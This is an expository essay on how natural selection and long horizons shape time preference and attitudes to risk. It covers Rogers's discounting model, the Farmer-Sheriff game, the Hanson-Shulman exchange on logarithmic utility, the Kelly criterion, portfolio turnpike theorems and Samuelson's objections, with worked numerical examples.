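where C is the cost to the mother, B is the benefit to the daughter, T is the length of a generation and ρ is the rate of population growth. The exponential term is there because a given number of births makes up a smaller share of a larger population.

The mother breaks even when B is 2e^(ρT) times C, which corresponds to an annual discount rate of (ln 2)/T + ρ. Rogers took the generation length T to be 28.9 years, from Taiwanese records for 1906, and assumed that population growth ρ was close to zero for most of human history, which gives a rate of 2.4% a year. Benefits to a grandchild count for a quarter as much as benefits to oneself, because a grandchild has a one in four chance of carrying the gene.

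If offspring are exact copies of their parent, they all carry the gene, so the factor of one half becomes 1. Its logarithm is then zero, and only the discount for population growth remains. Suppose a parent can give up 1 unit to provide her child with 1.5, in a population of constant size. Under exact copying, carriers of the gene for doing so gain 1.5 units for every unit they give up, so the gene spreads, whereas under sexual reproduction they gain only 0.75 on average and it dies out. Rogers attributes his disagreement with Hansson and Stuart to their assumption that parents and offspring are genetically identical.

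In 1997, Hanson used this contrast to predict that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would prevail as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. He expected this to lead to a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the rules of probability). The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also argued that selection favours patience.

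Rogers's figure of about 2% is less secure than the argument about copying. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also called *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, note that a 20-year-old mother might save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a 30-year-old mother for 30. By Rogers's reasoning, the first breaks even at 3.5% a year and the second at 2.3%, so no single interest rate is the break-even rate for both. They also object that he values all children alike, even though children who receive more are more likely to survive.

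Sexual reproduction may even make people more patient overall. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) models parents who divide their resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. As in Rogers's argument, sex halves the weight they give to each newborn, so they spend more on themselves. This makes them more likely to be alive later, which makes later resources more valuable to them.

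The factor of one half is better described as partiality than as impatience. With a constant population, and leaving aside differences in age, a benefit to a daughter counts half as much as the same benefit to her mother, whether it arrives in ten years or thirty. Rogers still expects young adults to discount heavily, because the number of children they can expect to have declines with age. He calculates that a 20-year-old woman should value an improvement in her survival at age 40 at only about 53% of the same improvement now, allowing for the chance that it will go to a descendant instead.

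### Early births and shared disasters

A lineage of exact copies can also favour agents that prefer earlier rewards, if the rewards are offspring. A child born now may have children of its own by the time a later child is born. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, work out how much this matters. Suppose an agent survives each year with probability S and has x₁ offspring on average at age one, x₂ at age two, and so on. When risks are independent, the factor φ by which the lineage grows each year satisfies

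1 = x₁(S/φ) + x₂(S/φ)² + x₃(S/φ)³ + …

Each year of delay multiplies a birth's contribution by S/φ. Agents that maximise the growth of their lineage therefore discount later births at the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of its members die each year, the discount rate is about 3%.

The predicted discount rate is too low to match how people behave. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality among our ancestors ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, and that long-run population growth was close to zero. Studies of modern people find discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year. Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared risks to survival, such as epidemics and failed harvests, explain part of the gap.

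Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* uses an extreme case to show why shared risks matter. Suppose that each year a population either doubles or dies out, with equal chance. A birth next year is then worth only half as much as a birth now, even though the population's expected size stays constant. The timing of a birth matters only if the population survives, and in that case the population doubles, so the later birth makes up half as large a share of it. Selection therefore favours agents that discount as if the population doubled every year.

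In a milder case, 2% of people die and the population grows by 2% in an ordinary year, but once every fifty years a disaster kills 63% of those who would otherwise have survived. Long-run growth is then zero. Because the disaster reduces every age group by the same fraction, it doesn't change whether a lineage gains more from having children early or late. Agents should therefore discount at 4%, the sum of growth and mortality in ordinary years, which is higher than the 3.3% given by adding long-run growth to average mortality.

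The effect is in the right direction but seems too small. To produce a discount rate of 12% with the same ordinary mortality, the population would have to grow by about 10% in ordinary years, much faster than people can reproduce. Robson and Samuelson also consider disasters that affect age groups differently. Some of these make discount rates fall with age, though agents still keep to their earlier plans.

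Selection favours early births in the model because they leave more descendants in the long run, so agents need not care less about the distant future to behave this way. An agent that wanted only a large lineage a thousand years from now, and understood population growth, would make the same choices. Evolution may well have produced a simple preference for having children early, but the model shows only that selection favours behaviour that looks impatient.

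### When resources are worth more now

A patient agent can also prefer to have resources early because they do more good then. In the model of parental transfers by Robson and colleagues, each extra unit of food helps a newborn less the more it already receives. A parent whose income is rising can give more next year, so an extra unit does more good this year. The parent's discount rate for food is then higher than the sum of the growth rate and the mortality rate. For example, if a newborn's chance of survival rises with the square root of the food it receives, and transfers rise by 4% a year, the discount rate is about 2 percentage points above that sum.

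Among hunter-gatherers, a person's food production rises until about age 45 and then declines. If transfers to children follow the same course, adults younger than 45 should look more impatient than their mortality rates would imply, and older adults should look more patient. Robson and colleagues say this roughly agrees with observations. The pattern comes from changes in income, and parents in the model discount later offspring no more than population growth and mortality require.

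The evolutionary biologists Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, apply a similar idea to an individual's own growth. They try to explain why, in data from 53 countries, people discounted a reward one year away by 46%, although the average annual risk of death was only about 0.15%. They suggest that people lose something by waiting even if the reward is certain to arrive. A person who receives a resource now can turn it into capital, which in this model includes a stronger body, a shelter, tools and skills. A person who waits loses the additional resources that this capital would have produced in the meantime.

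In their model, an individual first puts everything into capital and later puts everything into reproduction. When mortality doesn't depend on capital, the discount rate during growth equals the extra output per year from one more unit of capital. Suppose an individual with w units of capital produces 0.4√w units a year. The discount rate is then 20% with 1 unit of capital, 10% with 4 and 5% with 16. If the mortality rate is 2%, the individual stops growing at 100 units, when the extra output from one more unit has also fallen to 2%. From then on, mortality alone determines the discount rate.

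People with little capital should therefore be the least patient, and Mell and colleagues offer this as a reason why poverty and steep discounting go together. Someone who sleeps on the street loses a great deal by waiting a few months for the money to rent a room. But what people lose by waiting would explain a 46% discount over a year on its own only if they could turn each unit they received into about 1.85 units within the year. That may be true for some very poor people, but it is unlikely for the average person in 53 countries.

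A patient agent also acts as if it were impatient when waiting means giving up a better return. An investor who can earn 20% a year should refuse to swap 100 units now for 110 next year, however much she cares about the future. One way to tell her apart from an impatient agent is to see whether she invests the money. If she could borrow at 5%, she would instead accept the swap and borrow against the 110 to invest now.

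### The Farmer-Sheriff game

Selection can favour real impatience when other agents make threats. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, describe a game between Farmers, who grow wheat, and Sheriffs, who demand a share of it. When a Farmer and a Sheriff meet, the game has four steps:

1. The Sheriff sees how patient the Farmer is, invests some wheat in the means to punish her, and demands a payment.
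2. The Farmer plants some of her wheat and decides how much to pay.
3. The Farmer harvests her crop and makes the payment.
4. If she has paid less than the Sheriff demanded, he punishes her.

The punishment comes one period after the payment, so a Farmer with a discount factor of δ will pay at most δ times what she would lose from the punishment. The Sheriff demands exactly that much, so he gets less from an impatient Farmer. He also invests less in punishing her, because the investment earns him less, and this reduces his demand further.

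For example, suppose that planting k units yields √k, and that a Sheriff who invests k units can inflict a loss of 1.2√k. A fully patient Farmer plants 0.25 units and harvests 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25, and a patient Sheriff demands 0.72 from her. A Farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 plants only 0.0625 units and nets 0.19, but the Sheriff demands only 0.18. Impatience reduces her net gain by about 0.06 units in every round, but reduces the Sheriff's demand by 0.54 units whenever she meets one. She therefore does better by being impatient if she meets Sheriffs in more than about 12% of rounds.

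Farmers become only so impatient, because as their impatience grows, Sheriffs earn less from them and become rarer, and Farmers who seldom meet a Sheriff do better by being patient. Levine and colleagues use an approximation to show that the population can settle at a stable mixture if Farmers gain enough from each meeting, for instance through protection. In the example, if that gain is one unit, Farmers make up about 95% of the population and have an average discount factor of about 0.88.

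Sheriffs evolve towards complete patience, because a patient Sheriff invests the amount that brings him the most wheat. The population as a whole would produce more if Farmers were patient and planted more, and if Sheriffs were too impatient to spend wheat on punishment.

Impatience helps a Farmer only if Sheriffs know about it. If they couldn't tell Farmers apart, they would make the same demand of everyone, and selection would favour patient Farmers because they plant the best amount. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains how Sheriffs could find out. They learn how a Farmer behaved only after she dies, but they can then work out her discount factor from how much she planted. They also know who her children are and that patience is hereditary. The first impatient Farmer in a family loses part of her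 harvest and gets nothing in return, since Sheriffs don't yet know about her impatience. Her children face smaller demands, and if they gain more than she lost, the trait can spread.

In this game, selection acts on the preference itself. A patient Farmer who behaved as if she were impatient would still give in when the Sheriff threatened her, because the punishment would matter to her. The result depends on two limits that the model places on its agents. First, Farmers cannot commit to refusing a demand. A Farmer who could would not need to be impatient, and would keep all of the larger harvest. Second, Farmers care only about their own payoffs. A Farmer who cared about her descendants might plant less so that Sheriffs would think her children were impatient.

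### What patience leaves undecided

Patience affects how much an agent saves, but it doesn't determine how the agent should invest those savings. Suppose a patient agent saves 99% of its resources each period and puts all its savings into the risky option of the running bet, while a less patient agent saves 95% and puts a quarter of its savings into the risky option. If one coin flip per period decides the outcome for every risk-taker, the more patient lineage grows by a factor of 1.084 a period in the long run and the less patient one by 1.152. After 100 periods, the less patient lineage is about 400 times as large in the typical history. If the risky savings are spread over many separate coins, the factors are 1.287 for the more patient lineage and 1.164 for the less patient one, so the more patient lineage grows much faster.

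An agent's attitude to risk can change while its final value stays the same. Mell and colleagues find that individuals who maximise lifetime reproduction should be risk-averse while they are growing, especially at the start of life. Once they stop growing, they should be risk-neutral, because each extra unit of resources then adds the same amount to their reproduction.

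## How does foresight change an agent's attitude to risk?

Foresight affects an agent's induced preference, which is its attitude to today's gambles. Hanson expected far-sighted agents to have almost logarithmic induced preferences, whatever their final values, while Shulman thought that agents with a linear final value would tend to win.

### The exchange between Hanson and Shulman

In remarks that Hanson quotes in *Evolved Desires*, Shulman imagines lineages that share the Solar System before any has sent probes to other stars. A lineage that destroyed all its rivals at that stage would gain almost everything it could ever have. If its utility is linear in its final share, a 1% chance of victory is worth as much to it as a peaceful, equal division among 100 lineages. An agent with log utility would never take that chance, because defeat would leave it with nothing.

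Hanson referred Shulman to the theorems on logarithmic growth. Shulman replied that the main proof relies on infinitely many trials, in which a lineage that keeps accepting a small risk of extinction for faster growth is certain to die out eventually. A real contest has finitely many choices and finite resources.

How much this matters depends on the number of choices. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of wiping out the whole lineage and otherwise leaves it 5% larger than if it had refused. A lineage that takes 20 such gambles has an 82% chance of surviving, and if it does, it will be 2.7 times as large as a rival that refused them all. It is more likely than not to be ahead after any number of gambles up to 68, but not after more. Shulman's objection is therefore strong if a lineage faces a few dozen shared risks of this kind, but weak if it faces hundreds.

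Hanson answered with a mathematical argument and an evolutionary one. The mathematical argument concerns creatures that care only about their lineage's fraction of the Hubble volume (roughly, the observable universe) in a trillion years. Their final success is the product of their success in many short intervals. Hanson argued that if the intervals are not perfectly correlated, then as their number grows, the creatures' preferences over success in each interval quickly approach a logarithm for a wide range of attitudes to final success.

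The evolutionary argument is that a battle for the Solar System would be only one of many events that could end a lineage. Even if the agents knew it was the last such event, selection could not have given them a special attitude to it, because their ancestors had never faced a last one. An intelligence that worked out its very long-term preferences from its shorter-term ones would most naturally adopt log preferences at every timescale.

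The evolutionary argument is about which agents selection produces, and it assumes that those agents have survived many shared risks. It gives no reason why an agent that already has a linear final value would become cautious by looking ahead, and only the mathematical argument could give one.

### Why the formula fails

Hanson stated the mathematical argument as an equation. Let r₁, r₂, …, r_N be the factors by which a lineage's resources multiply in N periods. If U is the agent's final value and u is its preference over a single period's factor, then

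U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N).

He claimed that for most U, the function u gets close to a logarithm when N is large. But the equation permits only one kind of U, and N can be as small as two. Adding a constant to a utility function changes no choices, so let u(1) = 0. When every factor except the first is 1, the equation becomes U(r₁) = u(r₁), so the two functions are the same. When every factor except the first two is 1, it becomes

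u(r₁ × r₂) = u(r₁) + u(r₂).

Logarithms are the only increasing functions that turn products into sums in this way, so an agent that satisfies the equation already had a logarithmic final value. A linear final value doesn't satisfy the equation, because doubling one factor doubles the left-hand side but adds a fixed amount to the right-hand side, however large the other factors are.

Wei Dai gave a numerical counterexample in the comments. An agent whose value is linear in its final population faces 3,000 periods. In each, it chooses between 100 offspring for certain and an equal chance of 1 or 1,000. Everyone who gambles in a given period gets the same result, and results are independent between periods. The average base-10 logarithm of the number of offspring is 2 for the safe choice and 1.5 for the gamble, so an agent with log utility takes the safe choice. But the gamble averages 500.5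 offspring, so the agent with linear value gambles in all 3,000 periods. Its expected final population is about 10^2098 times what the safe choice would give.

The gambler needs at least 2,000 good periods to match a lineage that plays safe, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^75. Dai therefore accepted that selection favours log behaviour here, in the sense of typical dominance. The long future does not change the gambler's own attitude to risk, but Hanson's prediction about the winners still holds in this example because, as Sinn argued, lineages without log behaviour almost always fall behind.

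The idea that repetition leads to log preferences is still tempting. SimonM argues in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that the Kelly rule is better understood as a response to repeated bets than as a result of having logarithmic utility. A commenter suggested that the product of many independent factors is approximately log-normal, and that this might somehow bring most risk-averse planners close to the Kelly rule.

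The approximation shows why it doesn't. Suppose the logarithm of the growth factor has mean m and variance s² each period. After T periods, the logarithm of total growth has mean mT and variance s²T. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ, the logarithm of the certainty equivalent is then approximately

T × (m + (1 − γ)s²/2).

As the horizon lengthens, the variance term grows as fast as the mean term, so it never becomes negligible. It disappears only when γ = 1, which is log utility. In the running bet, the risky option has m = 0.091 and s² = 0.362. A linear agent (γ = 0) therefore values it at about 0.27 a period and an agent with γ = 2 at about −0.09, compared with 0.18 for the safe option. The linear agent prefers the risky option and the other agent prefers the safe one, whether the horizon is one period or a thousand.

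*Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, a reply that grew out of its author's comments on SimonM's post, describes giving up the same hope. The author had expected that a retirement saver with almost any risk-averse way of valuing final wealth would come to bet as if their utility were logarithmic, but dropped the idea after learning of Mossin's work on planning over many periods.

### Planning backwards from the end

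Backward induction gives the correct induced preference. Let U(w) be the agent's final value for holding w units when the contest ends. With one period to go, w units are worth

V₁(w) = the highest available average of U(w × Q),

where Q is the growth factor that results from the agent's choice. With two periods to go they are worth V₂(w), the highest available average of V₁(w × Q), and so on back to the present. The agent treats today's gamble as if V were its utility function. Economists call V an indirect or derived utility function.

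In the running bet with a linear final value, the risky option gives 1.3w on average one period from the end and the safe option gives 1.2w, so V₁(w) = 1.3w. Two periods from the end, V₂(w) = 1.69w, and twenty periods from the end, V₂₀(w) is about 190w. Each function is linear, so the agent is risk-neutral at every stage.

The same holds for any final value of the form w^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Because (w × Q)^(1−γ) equals w^(1−γ) × Q^(1−γ), the agent's present holdings factor out of the average. Each step backwards multiplies the utility function by a positive constant, or adds a constant for log utility, and neither changes its ranking of gambles. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that with independent returns, these power and log functions are the only final values for which choosing one period at a time is optimal. They include linear and even risk-seeking utility functions.

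In the published dialogue *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker worked backwards through Kelly's coin-tossing game, with a 60% chance of winning each toss, and found that a linear agent should bet everything every time, even though this almost certainly ruins it. He had expected the agent to bet small amounts early, to protect its later opportunities, and large amounts near the end.

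For other final values, foresight can change an agent's attitude to risk a great deal. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* gives the example of someone who needs $5 for the bus and cares about nothing else. If she has $2.50 and can't gamble, the money is worthless to her. If she can make a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin, $2.50 gives her a 50% chance of getting the fare, so it is worth half as much as $5. With two such bets available, $1.25 is worth a quarter as much as $5, and $3.75 is worth three quarters as much. As the number of available bets grows, her induced utility approaches a straight line from zero to $5 and is flat after that, so foresight makes her nearly risk-neutral below $5.

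*Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2002) gives the general condition that determines how a longer horizon affects risk-taking, for investors who care about their wealth at the end of one period or two. The condition depends on risk tolerance, −u′/u″, the reciprocal of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. When the safe asset pays no interest and investors can buy a claim on every possible outcome, a longer horizon makes them take more risk if risk tolerance rises with wealth at an increasing rate, and less if it rises at a decreasing rate. The horizon makes no difference if risk tolerance rises linearly with wealth, as it does for power and log utility functions.

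Foresight has two opposing effects on an investor's attitude to risk. An investor with another period ahead can adjust her later investments to how her early ones turn out, which makes early risks easier to bear. But she will also face more risk later, which may make her warier now. In a model with one safe and one risky asset, a longer horizon never turns a risk-averse investor into a risk-seeking one.

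Agents may do nearly as well with a little foresight as with a lot. In *Dynamic Investment, Risk Aversion, and Foresight Sensitivity*, Tesfatsion (1981) simulated investors whose aversion to a fixed gamble declines as they get richer. Investors who looked only one period ahead generally did worse than those who planned to the end. For one class of utility functions, investors who looked two periods ahead at every step did just as well as those who planned to the end.

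### The turnpike theorems

The true result closest to Hanson's claim is that a long horizon makes many different agents behave alike at first. For example, one agent might value ending with w units at ln(w + 10), as if it had ten extra units it could never lose, while another values it at −1/(w + 10). Both hold one unit and can divide their resources between the two options of the running bet, under a shared coin.

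| Periods left | Share at risk, ln(w + 10) | Share at risk, −1/(w + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | about 32% | about 16% |
| 30 | about 26% | about 13% |
| 50 | about 25% | about 12% |

With one period left, losing a fraction of a unit seems trivial next to the extra ten units, so both agents risk everything. With fifty periods left, they expect to finish with thousands of units, so the extra ten hardly matter. They therefore start out like agents with final values of ln w and −1/w, which risk 25% and about 12% respectively. Each agent's early choices depend on the shape of its final value at very large holdings.

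*Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) traces the history of such results. Mossin proved one for a special class of utility functions in 1968 and suggested extending it to others. Leland did so in 1972 and coined the name "portfolio turnpike", and Ross and Hakansson added further results in 1974. In the analogy, investors with a long horizon are like drivers on a long journey, who take the same main road wherever they started. Huberman and Ross then showed in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* (1983) that the best early policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion approaches a limit as wealth increases, although the "if" part needs important qualifications.

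Foresight produces log behaviour only when that limit is 1. The limit is zero for an agent that is cautious about its first thousand units but values everything beyond them in proportion to its amount. If the horizon is long enough, this agent takes the risky option of the running bet from the start, because the outcomes in which it holds far more than a thousand units account for most of its average utility. Hanson was right that foresight can erase differences between final values, but it does not erase differences in how agents value enormous holdings. If an agent values them linearly, as Shulman supposed, a long future makes it bolder.

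### Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule

Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, made a related objection to economists who recommended the Kelly rule to every long-term investor. Backward induction shows that the rule does not come close to maximising every investor's expected utility, however long the sequence, though Samuelson observes that experts have repeatedly been tempted to think otherwise.

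In the running bet, an agent with γ = 2 would choose to risk about an eighth of its resources each period. Switching to the Kelly rule, which risks a quarter, would leave it with more resources after 200 periods about 69% of the time. But by its own utility function, the switch is as bad as losing 64% of its final resources for certain, because it gives so much weight to the histories in which the bolder policy does worse. A linear agent also loses from switching to the Kelly rule, because the rule is too cautious for it. Over 20 periods, it would end with 58 units on average instead of 190.

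*Kelly* is *(just) about logarithmic utility* explains why the law of large numbers, which defenders of the rule often appeal to, isn't enough to justify it. In its example, a player starts with $100 and bets half her money on each of 100 fair coin tosses. Heads returns three times the stake and tails returns nothing, so each win doubles her money and each loss halves it. With 50 heads, she ends with the $100 she started with. But 51 heads leave her with $400 and 49 leave her with $25, an average of $212.50. A small change in the fraction of heads makes a large difference in money, and that difference grows as the split becomes less even.

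The Kelly rule has advantages that don't depend on log utility. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that it maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a large, distant target. He counts against it the extremely large bets it recommends when a short-term opportunity looks very favourable. SimonM defends the rule because, although he has no clear idea of his utility function, he knows he wants a way of betting that he can repeat without risking ruin. That is a sensible reason for a person to use the rule, but an agent with a linear final value would give up most of what it wants by following it.

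### When there is a limit to what can be won

Resources may also stop being useful, or run out. Suppose an agent's final value rises linearly with its resources up to 30 units and is flat beyond that, perhaps because it lives on an island with 30 units of land. It starts with one unit and has 20 periods to go, and each period it puts everything into either the safe or the risky option. Always choosing the safe option would give it 38 units, so it is certain to reach the cap, and no other plan can do better.

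If the agent gambles every time, it reaches the cap in only 25% of histories, and its final value averages 12.3. If it gambles only in the first period, a bad toss leaves it with 19 units at the end, which lowers the average to 24.6. After a bad toss it could gamble again to try to recover, but it could no longer be sure of reaching 30. It therefore refuses the risky option in every period.

A myopic agent with the same utility function takes the gamble at the start, because 1.3 is more than 1.2 and the cap is far away. It keeps gambling until it holds about 17 units. Foresight makes the agent cautious here, even though its utility is linear in the range where it starts.

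Caution is better only if the agent has enough time. With ten periods left, playing safe would leave it with 6.2 units, while gambling every time would give an average value of 7.4, even after allowing for the cap. The risk must also be shared. If the agent is a large lineage whose members toss separate coins, it reaches the cap in 13 periods by gambling and in 19 by playing safe, so caution has no advantage.

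A cap also changes what happens to an agent that bets everything in an endless series of games. Without a cap, the agent's average wealth can keep growing while its chance of ruin approaches certainty. Baker and his discussants concluded that if utility has an upper bound, an agent that always bets everything ends up with nothing, while one that follows the Kelly rule reaches the maximum. Shulman similarly wrote that when there is a finite amount to be won, expected value generally won't become astronomically large as extinction becomes almost certain. This weakens the case for expecting linear agents to keep betting until they are ruined, but it also means that they may often act like cautious agents.

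Shulman's own assumption, that final value is linear in the lineage's share of resources, also limits risk-neutrality, but more gradually. If the agent ends with x units and its rivals with a fixed y, its share is x/(x + y), and its relative risk aversion over its own resources (γ) is twice that share. An agent with 1% of all resources is almost risk-neutral (γ = 0.02), one with half is as cautious as an agent with log utility (γ = 1), and one with nearly everything has a γ close to 2.

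The effect is large in the running bet. Against a rival that always plays safe, a lineage that starts with 1% of the resources and gambles for 20 periods ends with an average share of 2.4%. If it starts with half the resources, the same policy reduces its average share to 29%. A planner can do better than either fixed policy by gambling while it is small and playing safe once it has been lucky. In Shulman's war for the Solar System, however, the winner also eliminates its rivals, so the lineages are gambling directly over shares. A lineage with the utility Shulman assumes would be exactly risk-neutral, whatever its size.

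### Gambles that add up instead of multiplying

In all these examples the stakes grow with the agent's holdings. Foresight has a different effect when the stakes are fixed and the results add up. The best-known example is in Samuelson's 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to accept 100 such bets.

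The colleague reasoned that over 100 tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson agreed about the probability, since 34 correct calls would be enough, but pointed out that the losses could reach $10,000. He then proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce must also refuse the series. When only one toss remains, such a person would prefer to skip it. A series of two is therefore worse than a single toss, which is already worse than nothing, and the same reasoning extends to any number of tosses.

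In a footnote, Samuelson warned against applying the theorem too broadly, because a long series might be worthwhile if the colleague would accept the single bet when he was richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting long series of good bets is quite usual and consistent with maximising expected utility.

Philosophers have used such cases to question whether risk aversion makes any difference in the long run. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argued that a prominent alternative to expected utility theory, designed to allow more risk aversion, recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory once agents choose between whole courses of action. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* examines a broader form of the argument, that risk-averse agents end up choosing as if they were risk-neutral.

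His main example is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble cures 1.01 people on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the sure option if it faces the choice once. If it must adopt one option for a series of independent choices, it prefers the gamble when the series has more than 2,540 choices. With utility ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, it switches to the gamble at about 5,060 choices.

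The switch happens because the average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 choices, the gambles cure 10,100 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The utility function is nearly straight over that range, so the agent prefers the gambles for their higher average. When each gamble instead multiplies the agent's resources, one period's luck changes everything the agent will ever have by a fixed proportion, so the utility function does not become nearly straight over the range of likely outcomes.

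Agents with constant absolute risk aversion are an exception. Their utility is −e^(−αw), and an exponential turns a sum into a product. If an agent that holds w takes n independent gambles, each with the same distribution of gains X, its expected utility is

−e^(−αw) × (average of e^(−αX))^n.

A single gamble is worth taking if the average in brackets is below 1, and the same condition applies to a hundred or a million of them. Suppose α is 0.005 per dollar. For Samuelson's bet the average is 1.0083, so the agent refuses. It would pay $1.65 to avoid one bet and $165 to avoid 100, even though 100 bets win $5,000 on average. Constant absolute risk aversion thus stays the same when an agent reasons backward through gambles that add to wealth, as constant relative risk aversion does for gambles that multiply it.

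An agent with utility −e^(−0.005w) − e^(−0.01w) becomes steadily less risk-averse as it gets richer, but it refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth and so, by Samuelson's theorem, refuses any series of them. Wilkinson therefore claims too much in stating a theorem that any agent whose absolute risk aversion always rises or always falls with wealth will side with the risk-neutral agent in a long enough series. Wilkinson's proof treats the worst outcomes as negligible because their probability shrinks as the series gets longer, but with this utility function the harm from those outcomes grows faster than their probability falls.

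Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that repetition can make an agent less willing to accept favourable bets. An agent with γ = 2 accepts one of Samuelson's bets if it has at least $401, but needs $1,103 to accept eleven, on which it could lose $1,100. Long-run arguments are therefore strongest when a run of losses can do little damage, as in the charity example, where the worst result is that nobody is cured.

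Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Dividing a risk into many independent parts makes it safer, whereas adding more risks of the same size increases the possible loss. A large lineage whose members toss separate coins has divided its risk in this way, so even a cautious objective for the whole lineage would favour gambling.

People may adjust their attitude to risk to suit the kind of gamble. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. This is consistent with the idea that they were trying to make their wealth grow quickly over time, and is harder to explain with a single fixed utility function for wealth.

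Wilkinson's strongest argument that risk aversion still matters is that some decisions are too large for later ones to average out. An agent with square-root utility who expects to take 10,000 small favourable gambles later in life may still refuse a favourable gamble now if the stakes are high enough. His examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war. The battle for the Solar System that Shulman describes would be a more extreme case, because a lineage that lost it would have no later gambles to take.

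## How does diversity in the population change who wins?

A population can be diverse in its members' bets, locations and attitudes to risk. When members make separate bets, selection favours risk-neutral agents, but only for a time that depends on the number of bets. This advantage can last if a lineage keeps spreading to new places as it grows, except against risks that affect every place at once. Under those shared risks, a lineage whose members differ in their attitudes to risk can outgrow one whose members all have log utility.

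### Gamblers as individuals and as a group

Suppose that in each round a bettor has a 75% chance of doubling her stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes half her money. A risk-neutral bettor, or gambler for short, stakes everything. Each bettor starts with $1, bets separately and keeps her own winnings.

A gambler's money multiplies by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 per round on average, and a Kelly bettor's by 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25. After 20 rounds, the averages are about $3,300 and $87. But a single loss ruins a gambler, so only 0.75^20 of the gamblers, or about 3 in 1,000, still have any money, and each of them has more than $1 million. A typical Kelly bettor has won 15 rounds, lost 5 and ended up with about $14.

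More than 99% of gamblers therefore finish behind every Kelly bettor, yet the gamblers are far richer as a group. With a thousand bettors of each type, there is a 96% chance that at least one gambler still has money after 20 rounds, and a single survivor would have about twelve times as much money as all the Kelly bettors combined.

### How long a group can rely on its luckiest members

On average, three quarters of the remaining gamblers survive each round, so a group of n has n × (3/4)^t members left after t rounds. This number falls to one when

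t = ln(n) / ln(4/3),

which is 24 rounds for a thousand gamblers, 48 for a million and 72 for a billion. There is about a 37% chance that every gambler has lost everything by then, and about a 95% chance ten rounds later.

The gamblers lose their lead all at once. If one gambler is left after 24 rounds, she has about $17 million, while a thousand Kelly bettors have about $212,000 in total. When she loses, the Kelly bettors hold all the money from then on.

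Adding gamblers protects the group only weakly, since a thousand times as many last only 24 rounds longer. Peters and Klein (2012) report Redner's argument in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* that a group must be exponentially larger to keep up with the average for longer. About three trillion gamblers would last 100 rounds, and about 10^80, one for every atom in the observable universe, would last roughly 640.

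Most risky growth doesn't threaten total ruin, and averaging then lasts longer. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, study N members whose resources grow independently, where σ² is the variance of each member's log growth per period. The group's total typically follows the average until about

t = 2 ln(N) / σ².

After that, the luckiest member holds much of the total, and the group's growth slows towards that of a typical individual. In the running bet, where σ² is 0.362, the formula gives about 38 periods for a thousand risk-takers and 76 for a million. The formula assumes continuous growth, but a direct calculation with coin tosses gives somewhat longer times, such as 45 periods for a thousand.

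Peters and Adamou also derive an exact expression for the slowdown. The expected growth rate of the group's log total is the average rate minus

(σ²/2) × (the expected sum of the members' squared shares of the total).

If a thousand members hold equal shares, this sum is 0.001 and the loss is negligible. If one member holds everything, the sum is 1 and the group grows like an individual. The loss depends on how concentrated the resources are, so a large group can still gain little from its size.

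A thousand risk-takers who keep their own winnings typically have more in total than a thousand safe players for over 250 periods, although by the end a few of the risk-takers hold most of that total.

Peters and Klein simulated groups of up to 1,024 members, using settings that made the average grow by 5% per unit of time while a typical individual's value shrank by 5%. Each time the group's size doubled, the typical group's average took about 2.7 time units longer to differ from the expected value by one starting unit. Peters and Klein also proved that every finite group eventually grows at the typical individual's rate. The winner therefore depends on both the size of the group and the number of rounds. A large enough group of gamblers will almost certainly be ahead of an equal number of Kelly bettors after any fixed number of rounds, but if the group's size is fixed and the game lasts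 long enough, the gamblers will almost certainly be ruined.

Some real populations would take a long time to reach the limit. *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) models incomes with a variance of up to 0.09 a year, and finds that a nation's population is large enough for its total income to grow at close to the average rate. By the formula above, ten million people with that variance would follow the average for about 360 years. The model assumes that each person's luck is independent, which would not be true in a recession or a war.

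### Most of the resources, or most of the worlds

The same arithmetic applies to a very large number of separate worlds, each with one gambler and one Kelly bettor who bet on the same coin. After 20 rounds, the gambler has over 99% of the money in about 3 worlds out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. Across all the worlds combined, gamblers have about 97% of the money.

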